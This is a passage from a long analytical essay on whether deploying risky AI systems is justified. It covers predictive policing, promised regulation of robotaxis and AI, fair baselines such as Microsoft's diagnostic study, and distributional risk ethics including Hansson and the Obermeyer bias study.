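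The defenders' reply is strongest when someone has to make the decision anyway. A judge must either release a defendant or not, so it is fair to ask whether a formula would produce better decisions. But nobody had to score 399,412 Chicagoans, and the police could have left most of them alone. RAND's study does not show whether the model chose better than officers would have, because it compared people on the list with people off it, not the model's choices with officers' choices.

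### The European ban and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. One is assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate somebody. The law firm Wiggin gives an example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which police predict crime solely from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

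The ban has a different basis from the objections of Wang and colleagues, who argue mainly that such systems don't do what their developers promise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the ban to the principle that the law should judge people on what they have done rather than on predictions of what they will do. Under that principle, even an accurate prediction would be objectionable.

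The ban has wide exceptions. Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. The ban also does not cover forecasts about places, predictions of administrative offences, or systems used only for national security. Systems that predict whether an individual will offend but are not banned count as high-risk, and their operators will have to provide human oversight and other safeguards.

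The ban might not have stopped Chicago's list. The first version forecast who would become a victim, which the ban does not cover. Later versions also forecast offenders, but the department could have argued that they used records of actual violence and that officers made the final decisions. The Commission's non-binding guidelines would require these factors to be real, substantial and meaningful. The ban does not require anyone to offer help to the people a system identifies.

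### Predicting homicide in Britain

The AI Act does not bind the British government. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice had been working on what its documents called the Homicide Prediction Project. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* reports that Greater Manchester Police had shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people. The documents also mentioned "future operationalisation".

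The ministry replied that this was research and not a tool in use. Setchi and colleagues published the results that December, in a study of 274,811 people with convictions. They used what the authorities knew about these people at the start of 2015 to predict who would be convicted of homicide or other serious non-sexual violence over the next nine years. About 4.2 percent of the group were convicted of such a crime in that period.

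The best models found people at higher risk. In data the models had not seen before, 18 percent of the men they flagged were later convicted of serious violence, compared with 4.5 percent of all men in the study. More than four in five flagged men were therefore false alarms. For women the figures were 4.5 and 1.9 percent. Logistic regression, an older statistical method, did almost as well as the newer ones. Adding the police data, the original reason for the project, did not significantly improve the predictions, though the data covered less than a tenth of the people and the researchers thought a larger sample might do better.

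Setchi and colleagues nevertheless recommended adding violence in prison to the ministry's risk scores, and encouraged police forces to consider building their own predictors for people with convictions. The ministry already scores more than 1,300 people a day for their risk of reoffending, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. Most of these people are in prison or on probation, where somebody has to decide how closely to supervise them, so the defenders' argument applies better here than it did in Chicago.

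The Ministry of Justice is now considering similar methods for children. An advisory panel of academics, practitioners and technologists first met in June 2026. The ministry's *Preventative Analytics for Youth Justice* (2026) reports members' concerns that children change quickly between the ages of 11 and 15, so earlier trends may not continue, and that describing their needs as "risk factors" could help to criminalise them. Some members also warned that a model might identify a concern about a child when nobody had the capacity to act on it, and wanted the ministry to make sure the resources were in place.

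## What the promised regulation turned into

Advocates of a risky AI system often argue that its benefits will exceed its harms as long as somebody regulates it. That can be true of a system that nobody should deploy. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. If somebody regulates the system well, its benefits will exceed its harms.
2. Somebody will regulate it well.
3. Therefore, its benefits will exceed its harms, and people should use it.

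Without premise 2, premise 1 gives no reason to deploy anything. Advocates usually argue mostly for premise 1 and leave premise 2 as an unstated condition.

In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, the philosophers Bhargava and Berkey argue that driving an ordinary car will become as wrong as driving drunk once driverless cars are as easy to buy, cost about the same, serve people's purposes equally well and put others at less risk. They argue that the state could then justifiably ban the sale of new ordinary cars, for much the same reasons that support compulsory vaccination. They would count even a 5 or 10 percent difference in risk as significant, so RAND's threshold might be enough to meet the risk condition.

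They say the argument is strictly conditional and don't argue in detail that its four conditions will be met, though they think each is reasonably likely. If each had an 80 percent chance and the conditions were independent, all four would hold only 41 percent of the time. With the same 80 percent chances, the real figure is probably higher, because a company that can build a safe car is also more likely to build a useful one, but it can't be above 80 percent.

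### The odds that make deployment worthwhile

The same kind of arithmetic works for regulation. If p is the probability that good regulation arrives, then

expected value = p × (value if regulated) + (1 − p) × (value if not),

where both values are measured against not deploying. Suppose a system is worth +100 with regulation and −150 without it. The sum is 100p − 150(1 − p), or 250p − 150, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.6. At even odds, deployment loses 25. In general, p has to exceed the possible loss divided by the gain and the loss added together. If the unregulated loss were only 25, odds of one in five would do.

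The probability p is the chance that every step needed for regulation to work succeeds. Someone has to write the rule, the regulator has to get accurate information and act on it, and the rule has to fix the problem. If those steps have chances of 90, 80 and 80 percent, each given that the earlier ones succeeded, p is 0.576. Deployment then has a negative expected value, even though each step is likely to succeed.

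Late regulation also reduces the net benefit. Suppose the example is spread over ten years, with each regulated year worth +10 and each unregulated year worth −15. If the rules are certain to come, but only after d years, the total is 10(10 − d) − 15d = 100 − 25d, so a four-year delay reduces the net benefit to zero.

A fixed stopping date makes deployment much easier to justify. Suppose the rules will arrive either at the end of the second year or never. Deployment is worth +50 if they arrive and −150 if they don't, so p, the probability that they arrive, has to exceed 0.75 for the expected benefit to be positive. If use has to stop after two years without rules, the worst outcome is −30, and p only has to exceed 0.375.

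This matters little when a system is beneficial without the promised rules. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people on city streets than human drivers would, even though no federal standard sets how well a driverless car must drive. The missing standard is therefore a weak objection to using them there, but a stronger one on freeways, where the cars kept entering closed lanes.

### Professor Procrastinate

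The formula assigns regulation a probability, as if it were an event outside the deployers' influence. But sometimes the people who want to deploy a system also promise to control it. Should they judge deployment by what they could do afterwards, or by what they will do?

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the standard example in 1986. Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, which he is able to do. If he declines, someone less suitable will write a decent one. But if he accepts, he will put the review off and never write it, which is the worst outcome.

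Jackson and Pargetter, whose view is called actualism, concluded that the professor ought to decline because he would not write the review if he accepted. They also held that he ought to accept and write, so on their view a person can have a duty to do two things together without a duty to do one of them. Possibilists reply that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. They object that actualism lets people escape duties through their own faults, since a more reliable professor would have a duty to accept.

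The obvious problem with possibilism is that following its advice leaves the book without a review. Possibilists such as Michael Zimmerman answer that the professor also has a conditional duty to decline if he isn't going to write the review. Douglas Portmore defends a position between the two, called securitism, on which what the professor should do depends on what he can make sure of now. He should accept if a firm resolution today would get the review written, and decline if no resolution he could form today would last.

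Possibilism does not help a company that promises regulation by somebody else. The company cannot choose what the regulator does, so possibilists and actualists should both estimate what the regulator will do. Their dispute matters when one organisation controls both steps, as in Chicago, where the police compiled the list and were also supposed to connect people on it with help. A possibilist could say that the department ought to have made the list because it could have offered the help too. An actualist would object that it was never going to offer help to most of the people listed.

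The securitist question seems the most useful one for organisations, because they can bind themselves in ways an absent-minded professor can't. Before deploying, a police department can set aside the money for social services, hire the staff and fix a date on which the scores will expire if nobody has received help. If it won't do any of that, its promise is poor evidence about what it will do later. A new chief or a new government can still undo these commitments.

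### How the condition fared in the eight cases

| What became of the safeguard | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Written down and enforced | Eye screening | The FDA enforced most of its controls before the first sale |
| | Cruise | California suspended its permits, after Cruise had left the dragging out of its account |
| | Waymo | California barred it from carrying passengers on freeways after repeated faults |
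| Written down, not enforced | Breast screening software of 1998 | Radiologists were to read each scan unaided first, but nobody checked |
| Postponed | Sepsis alert | The FDA named such tools as devices four years after Epic's release, and hospitals kept using it |
| Absent | RAND's early launch | Nobody had an accepted test for "10 percent safer" |
| | Place-based prediction | The company limited the input data, and nobody had to watch the results |
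| | Chicago's list | One of 22 districts formally offered help |

Enforcement was strongest where an agency could withhold or withdraw permission from a single company, and weakest where the safeguard depended on what thousands of people did after the sale, such as radiologists reading carefully or police commanders arranging services. The eye-screening system has the same weakness with follow-up appointments.

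Eight well-known cases can't supply a value for p, because journalists and researchers write more about conspicuous failures than about safeguards that work. Recent rule changes, particularly for driverless cars, give a better idea of how such promises turn out.

### What American regulators learn about crashes

In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes that involved automated driving, expecting the data to help it identify safety problems quickly. Cruise later paid a penalty for incomplete reports. After the 2024 election, some people speculated that the new administration would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The administration kept the order but eased the reporting requirements.

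NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires companies to report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For self-driving cars, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle was towed. Other crashes involving these cars go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the car hit something, or if no other vehicle was involved. Companies that fail to report risk penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

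A company therefore no longer has to report that another driver bumped its robotaxi and did $800 of damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that such minor collisions seldom helped its investigations. The changes cut the estimated paperwork from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year, about 175 for each of some 110 companies. This makes sense for finding defects, but the missing reports include many minor rear-end collisions, which could help show whether robotaxis brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the new version also did little about companies that fail to report crashes.

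The larger gap is mileage, which companies still don't have to report. When NHTSA first published the data, it warned that nobody could use them to compare manufacturers. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, agreed that the reports were not enough to establish how safe the systems were. In May 2026 NHTSA again declined to collect mileage, and declined to require independent checks of the reports. It called the order an early-warning mechanism, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and argued that checks would delay reports it needs while evidence is fresh. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation.

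The early warning works to some extent. In May 2026 NHTSA began investigating the driverless-car company Avride after reviewing video of several incidents and the company's own crash reports, according to Covington (2026). But without mileage data, the agency cannot check whether the cars crash less often than human drivers do.

Reporting mileage would probably take companies little extra time. NHTSA expects 67 companies to file reports on automated driving and allows two hours for each crash report. If each quarterly mileage report also took two hours, the reports would add 67 × 4 × 2 = 536 hours a year, less than 3 percent of the current total.

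The order also expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation. If that regulation is delayed, the reporting duty could lapse before the agency has finished the safety standards that the reports are meant to inform.

### A standard for how the cars drive

Those standards are still at an early stage. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and objective tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish before the president's term ends in January 2029. The Department of Transportation made the first such standards part of its national strategy in September 2026, according to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

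Removing old requirements has gone faster. In the first half of 2026 NHTSA made four proposals to relax rules on things such as gear displays, windscreen wipers and brake pedals for cars without manual controls. Most of this is reasonable, because a computer doesn't look through the windscreen. The brake proposal keeps the existing tests of stopping distance, but as NHTSA acknowledged, these don't test whether the software brakes when it should, and no federal standard does. The brakes on Cruise's car worked, but after the car had stopped, its software misjudged the collision and pulled over, dragging the pedestrian.

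NHTSA also withdrew AV STEP, a voluntary oversight programme that the previous administration had proposed in its last days. Covington reports that companies had indicated few would join, while safety groups thought a voluntary scheme too weak. An executive order also requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one. This makes any new standard harder to issue but needn't block it, since NHTSA published 14 deregulatory rules on 3 June alone.

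Specific problems have led to narrower efforts. In July, Morrison told companies to keep their cars from interfering with emergency crews. Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set standard procedures for driverless cars at fires, crashes and road closures, according to Maxwell (2026) in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*.

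### The SELF DRIVE Act

The most ambitious proposal is the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in Congress in February. Manufacturers could not sell an automated driving system without a safety case that supports the conclusion that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would also have to describe the conditions the system is designed for and explain how the system detects pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses, and how it reaches a safe stop.

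Under the draft bill, the manufacturer would certify its own safety case and give it to NHTSA only on request. American carmakers already certify ordinary cars this way, but the standards for those cars contain measurable tests. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the draft relied on words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", whereas existing law requires federal vehicle standards to use objective terms. If a company thinks its car responds appropriately to school buses and the regulator disagrees, it isn't clear whose view would prevail.

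The SELF DRIVE Act also has no baseline. Its only test is whether the risk is unreasonable, which leaves the comparison to the manufacturer. A separate bill on driverless trucks would require a safety case showing that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one, according to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026). Despite its title, that source describes a 62–2 vote in a House committee, not a vote of the full House.

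The bill would fix the largest data gap in the present rules by requiring quarterly mileage reports, though only for five years. It would also replace NHTSA's crash-reporting order for driverless cars, giving companies at least 30 days to report a serious crash instead of five days after learning of it.

The bill's limits on states may be its most consequential part. If a manufacturer had a safety case, states could not prohibit the sale of its cars or require their own reports of crashes that the federal rules cover. Supporters argue that it isn't practical for companies to build cars for dozens of sets of rules. But in the Cruise and Waymo cases, California's DMV took the cars off the road or the freeway, while federal regulators acted more slowly. Sidley thinks the wording may still let a state revoke an operating licence. If it doesn't, the bill would replace the safeguard that has worked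 best so far with an untried one. Victims could still sue under the common law.

An industry group that represents Waymo and carmakers has lobbied for the bill and unions have opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Gus Bilirakis, the chair of the subcommittee that considered it, made the familiar argument that driverless cars will save lives because human error causes most crashes.

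Congress did not enact the versions of the bill introduced in 2017 and 2021. At a hearing in January 2026, the chair of the full committee, Brett Guthrie, agreed that the 2026 version "will need more time", Smart Cities Dive reported. The subcommittee approved it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, according to The Lobby News' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), but by June the full committee had reached no consensus. Its leaders hoped to attach the bill to a large transport funding bill due by 30 September. Congress instead extended the existing transport law to 11 December, as APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026) reports. The SELF DRIVE Act's deadline for the crash and mileage rule was also 30 September, which passed before the bill became law.

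Even if the bill passes, the safety-case standard would not be due until September 2027, and if the government missed that deadline, it would only have to send Congress a report explaining why.

### Federal agencies and the European Union

A government has more control over its own use of AI. In March 2024 the White House Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued memo M-24-10 on AI that affects people's safety or rights. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to test such systems in realistic conditions, monitor them and assess their risks, or stop using them. Under the memo's net-benefit test, agencies should not use a system unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks.

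This reverses the usual order, because use ends if the safeguards aren't put in place. But under the memo, an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement, and the budget office could extend the deadline for a particular system by up to a year, which it did for some. In April 2025 a new administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, which kept the basic structure, including testing, monitoring, human oversight and the duty to stop using systems that fall short, but gave agencies another year to comply. An agency with a full extension under the first memo could therefore have run a system without the required safeguards until April 2026, two years after the original promise.

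Most of the safeguards survived a change of government, which is more than many people expected. But a stopping date is only as reliable as the office that sets it, and in the ten-year example the benefit disappears if somebody can keep postponing the date.

The European Union wrote its safeguards into law in the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include many tools for policing and for assessing individuals, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The duties for AI built into products covered by other safety laws were due a year later. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month.

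The European Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. That is a fair reason, since companies that don't know how to comply may produce paperwork instead of safety. But the delay applies only to the duties, so companies can go on selling the systems in the meantime. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly or they are meant for public authorities. A later start therefore exempts more systems. In the ten-year example, a 16-month delay would reduce the system's value by a third.

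### When rules have to follow use

Regulators often can't write good rules before anyone uses a technology. For driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock calculated that no feasible test programme could cover enough miles to show a small reduction in deaths. Use also reveals faults that few people would have thought to test for. NHTSA's planned competencies follow incidents in which cars drove into construction zones and failed to stop for school buses. A standard written in 2017 might have missed both problems, or written unnecessary requirements into law.

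In the ten-year example, suppose again that good rules will arrive at the end of the second year or never. Waiting for them is worth 80 if they come and nothing if they don't. Deploying immediately, with a stopping date after two years, is worth 50 if they come and −30 if they don't. Waiting is better by 30 either way, so this reply works only if deploying first raises the probability of good rules by more than 30/80, or 37.5 percentage points.

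That is a lot to expect of full deployment, but a pilot needs to achieve much less. With a tenth as many users in the first two years, the early loss falls from 30 to 3, and the pilot is worthwhile if it raises the chance of good rules by about 4 points. A pilot provides less evidence than full deployment, but because it causes a tenth of the harm, it can be worthwhile even if it provides much less. With the eye-screening system, the FDA also showed that a trial of 900 people is sometimes enough to write the main rules before the first sale.

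The reply works only if deployment produces evidence that regulators can use. Waymo comes closest, because it publishes its mileage and outside researchers have compared its crashes with those of human drivers. Regulators learned much less from the years of experience gained by Cruise, PredPol's customers and the hospitals that switched on Epic's alert without testing it. NHTSA is now relying on experience to shape its standards while declining to collect the mileage needed to work out how often the cars fail.

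## Compared with what, and at whose risk

Even a well-regulated system is a gain only compared with some alternative. For each of the eight cases, the table lists the baseline advocates used and the fairest one available, which is either an option the deployer could have taken or the best comparison researchers have made.

| Case | Advocates' baseline | Fairest available baseline | How the result changes |
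|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's early launch | The average human driver | A person driving a modern car with emergency braking | A car 10 percent safer than average may be no safer at all. The long-run case survives if the cars improve quickly after launch |
| Cruise | Ride-hail drivers in San Francisco | Cruise's own cars with a safety driver, which it could already run citywide | The crash figures give no reason to remove the safety driver, who would very probably have prevented the dragging |
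| Waymo | Human drivers on the same streets | The same, in the insurance institute's outside study | 81 percent fewer injury crashes instead of 82. Nobody has a baseline for closed freeway lanes |
| Breast screening software of 1998 | One radiologist, who finds 80 cancers in 100 | One radiologist in an ordinary clinic, without the software | The promised gain of almost 8 cancers in 100 disappears |
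| Eye screening | An eye examination that half of patients skip | The same camera in the clinic, with a person reading the photographs | Much of the gain in attendance remains without the software, which adds an immediate result |
| Sepsis alert | A checklist of four vital signs and blood results | Doctors and nurses already treating the patients | The 843 correct flags shrink to 183 for patients whom staff had not treated promptly |
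| Place-based prediction | No patrols in the marked boxes | Patrols that follow an analyst's map | A 7.4 percent cut in crime becomes about 1 percent, which chance could easily produce |
| Chicago's list | Officers' own judgment about whom to watch | Arrestees with similar links to victims who were not on the list | No clear difference in who got shot |

Only Waymo's measured gain holds up almost completely. The other advocates were sometimes right about their own baselines, but several compared only two options when at least three existed. The option they left out was often an ordinary improvement, such as emergency braking in every new car or a human reader for the clinic's photographs.

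A baseline can also be fair in one country and unfair in another. The Swedish mammography trial's baseline of two human readers, for example, would be unfair in most American clinics.

### Demsetz's complaint about ideal comparisons

In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz criticised the habit of comparing real arrangements with ideal ones. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets would pay for too little research and invention. Demsetz did not think this was enough to justify government funding. Government programmes have their own waste and mistakes, so showing that markets fall short of the ideal does not show which of the two would do better.

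Demsetz criticized what he called the "nirvana approach", which presents the choice as one "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint*, 2021). He argued that economists should instead compare real arrangements with each other.

Demsetz thought the nirvana approach made people prone to three errors, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) lists under their original names. The "grass is always greener" fallacy is to treat a fault in one arrangement as proof that another would be better. Someone commits it if they see a Waymo car pass a stopped school bus and conclude that people should drive instead, without knowing how often human drivers do the same. The "free lunch" fallacy is to ignore the cost of getting something better. PredPol's supporters committed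 it when they counted officers' spare time as free, and a critic would commit it by demanding two radiologists for every American mammogram without working out where to find them.

The "people could be different" fallacy assumes that people will behave better than they do. Critics risk committing it when they compare a driverless car with a driver who is always sober and attentive. The FDA came close to committing it in 1998, when it relied on radiologists to read images as carefully as before, even though they would soon see the computer's marks.

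So the complaint applies equally to critics who compare AI with perfection and to advocates who compare AI as they promise to run it with people as they perform now. Suppose people doing some job now cause 100 injuries a year and would cause 80 with better training. An AI system would cause 70 if its operators kept every promise, and 90 if they ran it the way operators usually do.

| | People as they are (100) | People with better training (80) |
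|---|---|---|
| AI as promised (70) | 30 fewer injuries | 10 fewer |
| AI as operators usually run it (90) | 10 fewer | 10 more |

Advocates will tend to quote the 30 fewer injuries, and critics the 10 more. Demsetz's rule favours comparing the system as people will really run it with the job as they do it now, which gives 10 fewer injuries. Either side can justify a more favourable figure by acting to make it true. If a hospital has already paid for the training, 80 is the right baseline, and if an operator has a record of keeping its promises, 70 is the right harm figure for the AI.

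The rule leaves open who decides which alternatives are realistic. If a hospital refuses to hire a second pharmacist, the company selling it the software has to take that decision as given, and can fairly leave the second pharmacist out of its comparison. The hospital can't do the same, because it would be using one of its own decisions to excuse another.

Even people who believe in Demsetz's rule can easily break it. Cole (2013) argues in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis* that Demsetz's own 1967 paper on property rights is a perfect example of the nirvana approach, because it claimed to compare several institutions but analysed only one.

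### Microsoft's simulated patients

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 is a good test of these ideas. In its system, MAI-DxO, a program called an orchestrator has an AI model act as a panel of doctors, who decide step by step what to ask the patient, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on more than 300 very unusual cases.

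Those cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the research, describes turning 304 of them into interactive tests. Another language model, the "Gatekeeper", reveals information from the case file only when the doctor or AI system asks for it. This is a much better test than a multiple-choice exam, where the question already contains the important facts.

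The size of the AI system's lead depends on what resources the physicians could use. In the 2025 version, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, Microsoft barred them from search engines, textbooks and colleagues, and they got 19.9 percent of cases right. For the 2026 study, it also tested physicians who could use textbooks and the internet, a fairer comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives both results. The comparison with a plain language model comes from Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting.

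| Baseline for the 304 journal cases | Baseline's score | MAI-DxO's lead (at 83%) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 22% | 61 points |
| Physicians with textbooks and the internet | 36% | 47 points |
| GPT-5, an OpenAI model, with a short prompt | 78.9% | 4 points |
| Specialists or hospital teams | Nobody tested them | Unknown |

Specialists or teams normally handle cases this hard, so they are the natural baseline for the journal set. A general physician who scores 36 percent alone would usually refer the patient, and the test could not give credit for a referral.

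The comparison with GPT-5 matters to a hospital deciding what to buy. Most of the gain over physicians came from the underlying model. The orchestrator added about four points and cut the estimated cost of a case by about $3,000, from roughly $8,400. It helped weaker models more. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and physicians 47, but the orchestrator barely improved on GPT-5 in accuracy or cost.

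Simulated cases also leave out much of a doctor's work. A real patient may forget a symptom or hide one, and a doctor may miss a rash that the case file describes. Every patient in the journal set had a serious, unusual illness, so the results can't show how often the system would send a healthy person for needless tests. Nobody received treatment, so diagnostic accuracy here is a surrogate outcome. The costs are estimates, including those for a cheaper version of the system that scored 81 percent.

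Dominic King, who runs Microsoft's health AI unit, makes a related criticism of older tests that present all the facts at once: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Microsoft's method removes the summary, but the Gatekeeper still answers from a file that experts wrote after they knew the diagnosis. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, had a similar reservation about a different *Science* study, in which a language model gave second opinions on emergency patients. He objects in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model was not making decisions in real time or managing patients.

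Microsoft's best reply is King's argument that the main problem in health care is a growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply. For someone who can't get an appointment with a specialist, the real alternative may be a general physician with reference books, and then the 47-point lead is the relevant one. But that person may also be able to describe their symptoms to an ordinary chatbot, which makes the 4-point lead relevant too.

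Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO next with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will get their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to the system, so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the doctors'. These doctors will be able to consult colleagues, order tests and examine the patient, which makes them a much fairer baseline. The study can show how often the system and the doctors agree, and perhaps which was right, but not whether patients would do better if doctors followed the system, because all of them will get usual care.

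### Winners who could pay the losers

A fair baseline still leaves open who gains and who loses. Economists' standard test comes from papers that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each published in 1939. Under this Kaldor–Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay compensation. Kaldor's example was the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which lowered the price of bread and the income of landlords. He thought economists could recommend the repeal, but that whether to compensate the landlords was a political question.

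Most net-benefit arguments rely on this test implicitly. Suppose a hospital network sees 100,000 emergency patients a year, and its doctors miss a dangerous condition in 40 of every 10,000 patients, regardless of age. New software misses 24 in 10,000 among patients under 75 but 60 in 10,000 among those 75 and older, because its training data included few older patients.

| Patients | Number | Missed by doctors | Missed by software | Change |
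|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 80,000 | 320 | 192 | −128 |
| 75 and over | 20,000 | 80 | 120 | +40 |
| All | 100,000 | 400 | 312 | −88 |

The total falls by 22 percent, but older patients' risk rises by half. If every missed condition counts the same, the gain is 3.2 times the loss, and the software passes the Kaldor–Hicks test.

The most practical reason to look at groups separately is that it can reveal a better option, even for somebody who cares only about totals. If the network uses the software for younger patients and keeps doctors for older ones, it misses 192 + 80 = 272 conditions, which is 40 fewer than with the software alone, and makes neither group worse off. This requires doctors' time for 20,000 patients. Dividing patients this way doesn't always work, because sometimes nobody can tell in advance which patients the software will serve badly.

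Hypothetical compensation does little for the people harmed when real compensation is so hard to arrange. Cruise could pay the woman its car dragged because it was clear who she was and what had hurt her, but an older patient whose condition the software missed would probably never learn that a doctor would have caught it.

Analysts also usually measure gains and losses by what people would pay. A rich person will pay more than a poor one to avoid the same danger, so a change that moves risk from rich to poor can pass the test partly because the losers are poor. Many government analysts avoid this by using a single value for every life, but then the result no longer depends on what the winners could pay.

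### Hansson on weighing one person's risk against another's benefit

Hansson's criticism of the weighing principle is more fundamental than the practical problems of compensation. If only the sum matters, a large enough advantage to some people can justify any disadvantage to someone else, as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* also observes. The sum is the same whether a person takes a risk for their own benefit or has it imposed on them by others.

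*Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (Hansson, 2003) begins instead with the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless a good enough reason overrides it. For Hansson, there is such a reason if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. In ordinary driving, for example, each driver endangers the others but also gets to drive, so most of them are better off than they would be without the system.

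Steigleder points out in *Risk and Rights* that a right against risk has to be qualified, because modern life constantly involves endangering others and an unqualified right would drastically restrict what anybody could do. But Steigleder also thinks that an ethics of rights can't treat imposing risk as generally harmless, so it has to decide which impositions are acceptable.

Applying Hansson's criterion gives different results from comparing totals. Waymo does well on city streets, because the pedestrians around its cars are less likely to get hurt. A Waymo will still hit some pedestrians whom a human driver would have avoided, but the criterion concerns risk, and each of them faced a lower risk beforehand. Crews in closed freeway lanes have a stronger complaint, since they face a new danger and would benefit only when they are somewhere else. Chicago's list clearly fails, because the people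 on it got more attention from the police and hardly any help. In the hospital example, the software fails for the older patients, however much it helps the younger ones.

The criterion is stricter than a net-benefit test. It is looser than giving a veto to anyone who might lose from a particular decision, because Hansson judges the whole system of risks and benefits a person lives under. That makes it more realistic but harder to apply. For example, the hospital network could argue that older patients gain from its other services, and it would be hard to say how many of those services to count.

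Whether a risk works to somebody's advantage also depends on whose estimate they use. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* notes that, for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk. In the example, a younger patient's risk is supposed to fall from 40 to 24 in 10,000. If the patient thinks there is a one in ten chance that the developers have made a serious mistake and the true rate is 200 in 10,000, the expected rate is 0.9 × 24 + 0.1 × 200 = 41.6, worse than the doctors' 40. The patient could reasonably refuse without disputing anything in the developers' calculation. A trial run by outsiders would do more to change the patient's mind than a lower average risk.

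### Cost as a stand-in for need

In the hospital example, the network could discover the older patients' losses by counting missed conditions in each group. In other cases, the measure itself hides the loss. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Programs of this type affected millions of people.

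The software gave each patient a risk score. At the hospital the researchers studied, the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores automatically qualified for help. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be considerably sicker to get the same help.

This happened because the developers had trained the software to predict the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient was. Cost rises with illness because sick people use more care, but unequal access meant that the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white one. The software predicted costs about as accurately for both groups, so anyone checking only its cost predictions would have found little wrong.

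Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The study's abstract calls this the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help, which makes it sound as if almost half of all Black patients would get it. Black patients made up about 12 percent of all patients, so a Black patient's chance of qualifying would rise from roughly 4.4 to 11.6 percent, and a white patient's would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 percent.

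The correction therefore also disadvantages some people, the healthier white patients who lose their places. It is still easy to defend, because the programme exists to help the sickest patients and would now do that better. The original total was measured in the wrong unit, so correcting it does not mean giving up total benefit for fairness.

The researchers also worked with the software's manufacturer to train a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost, without using race in the score. This reduced the bias, measured as the extra chronic illnesses among Black patients compared with White patients with the same score, by 84 percent.

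### The people a refusal harms

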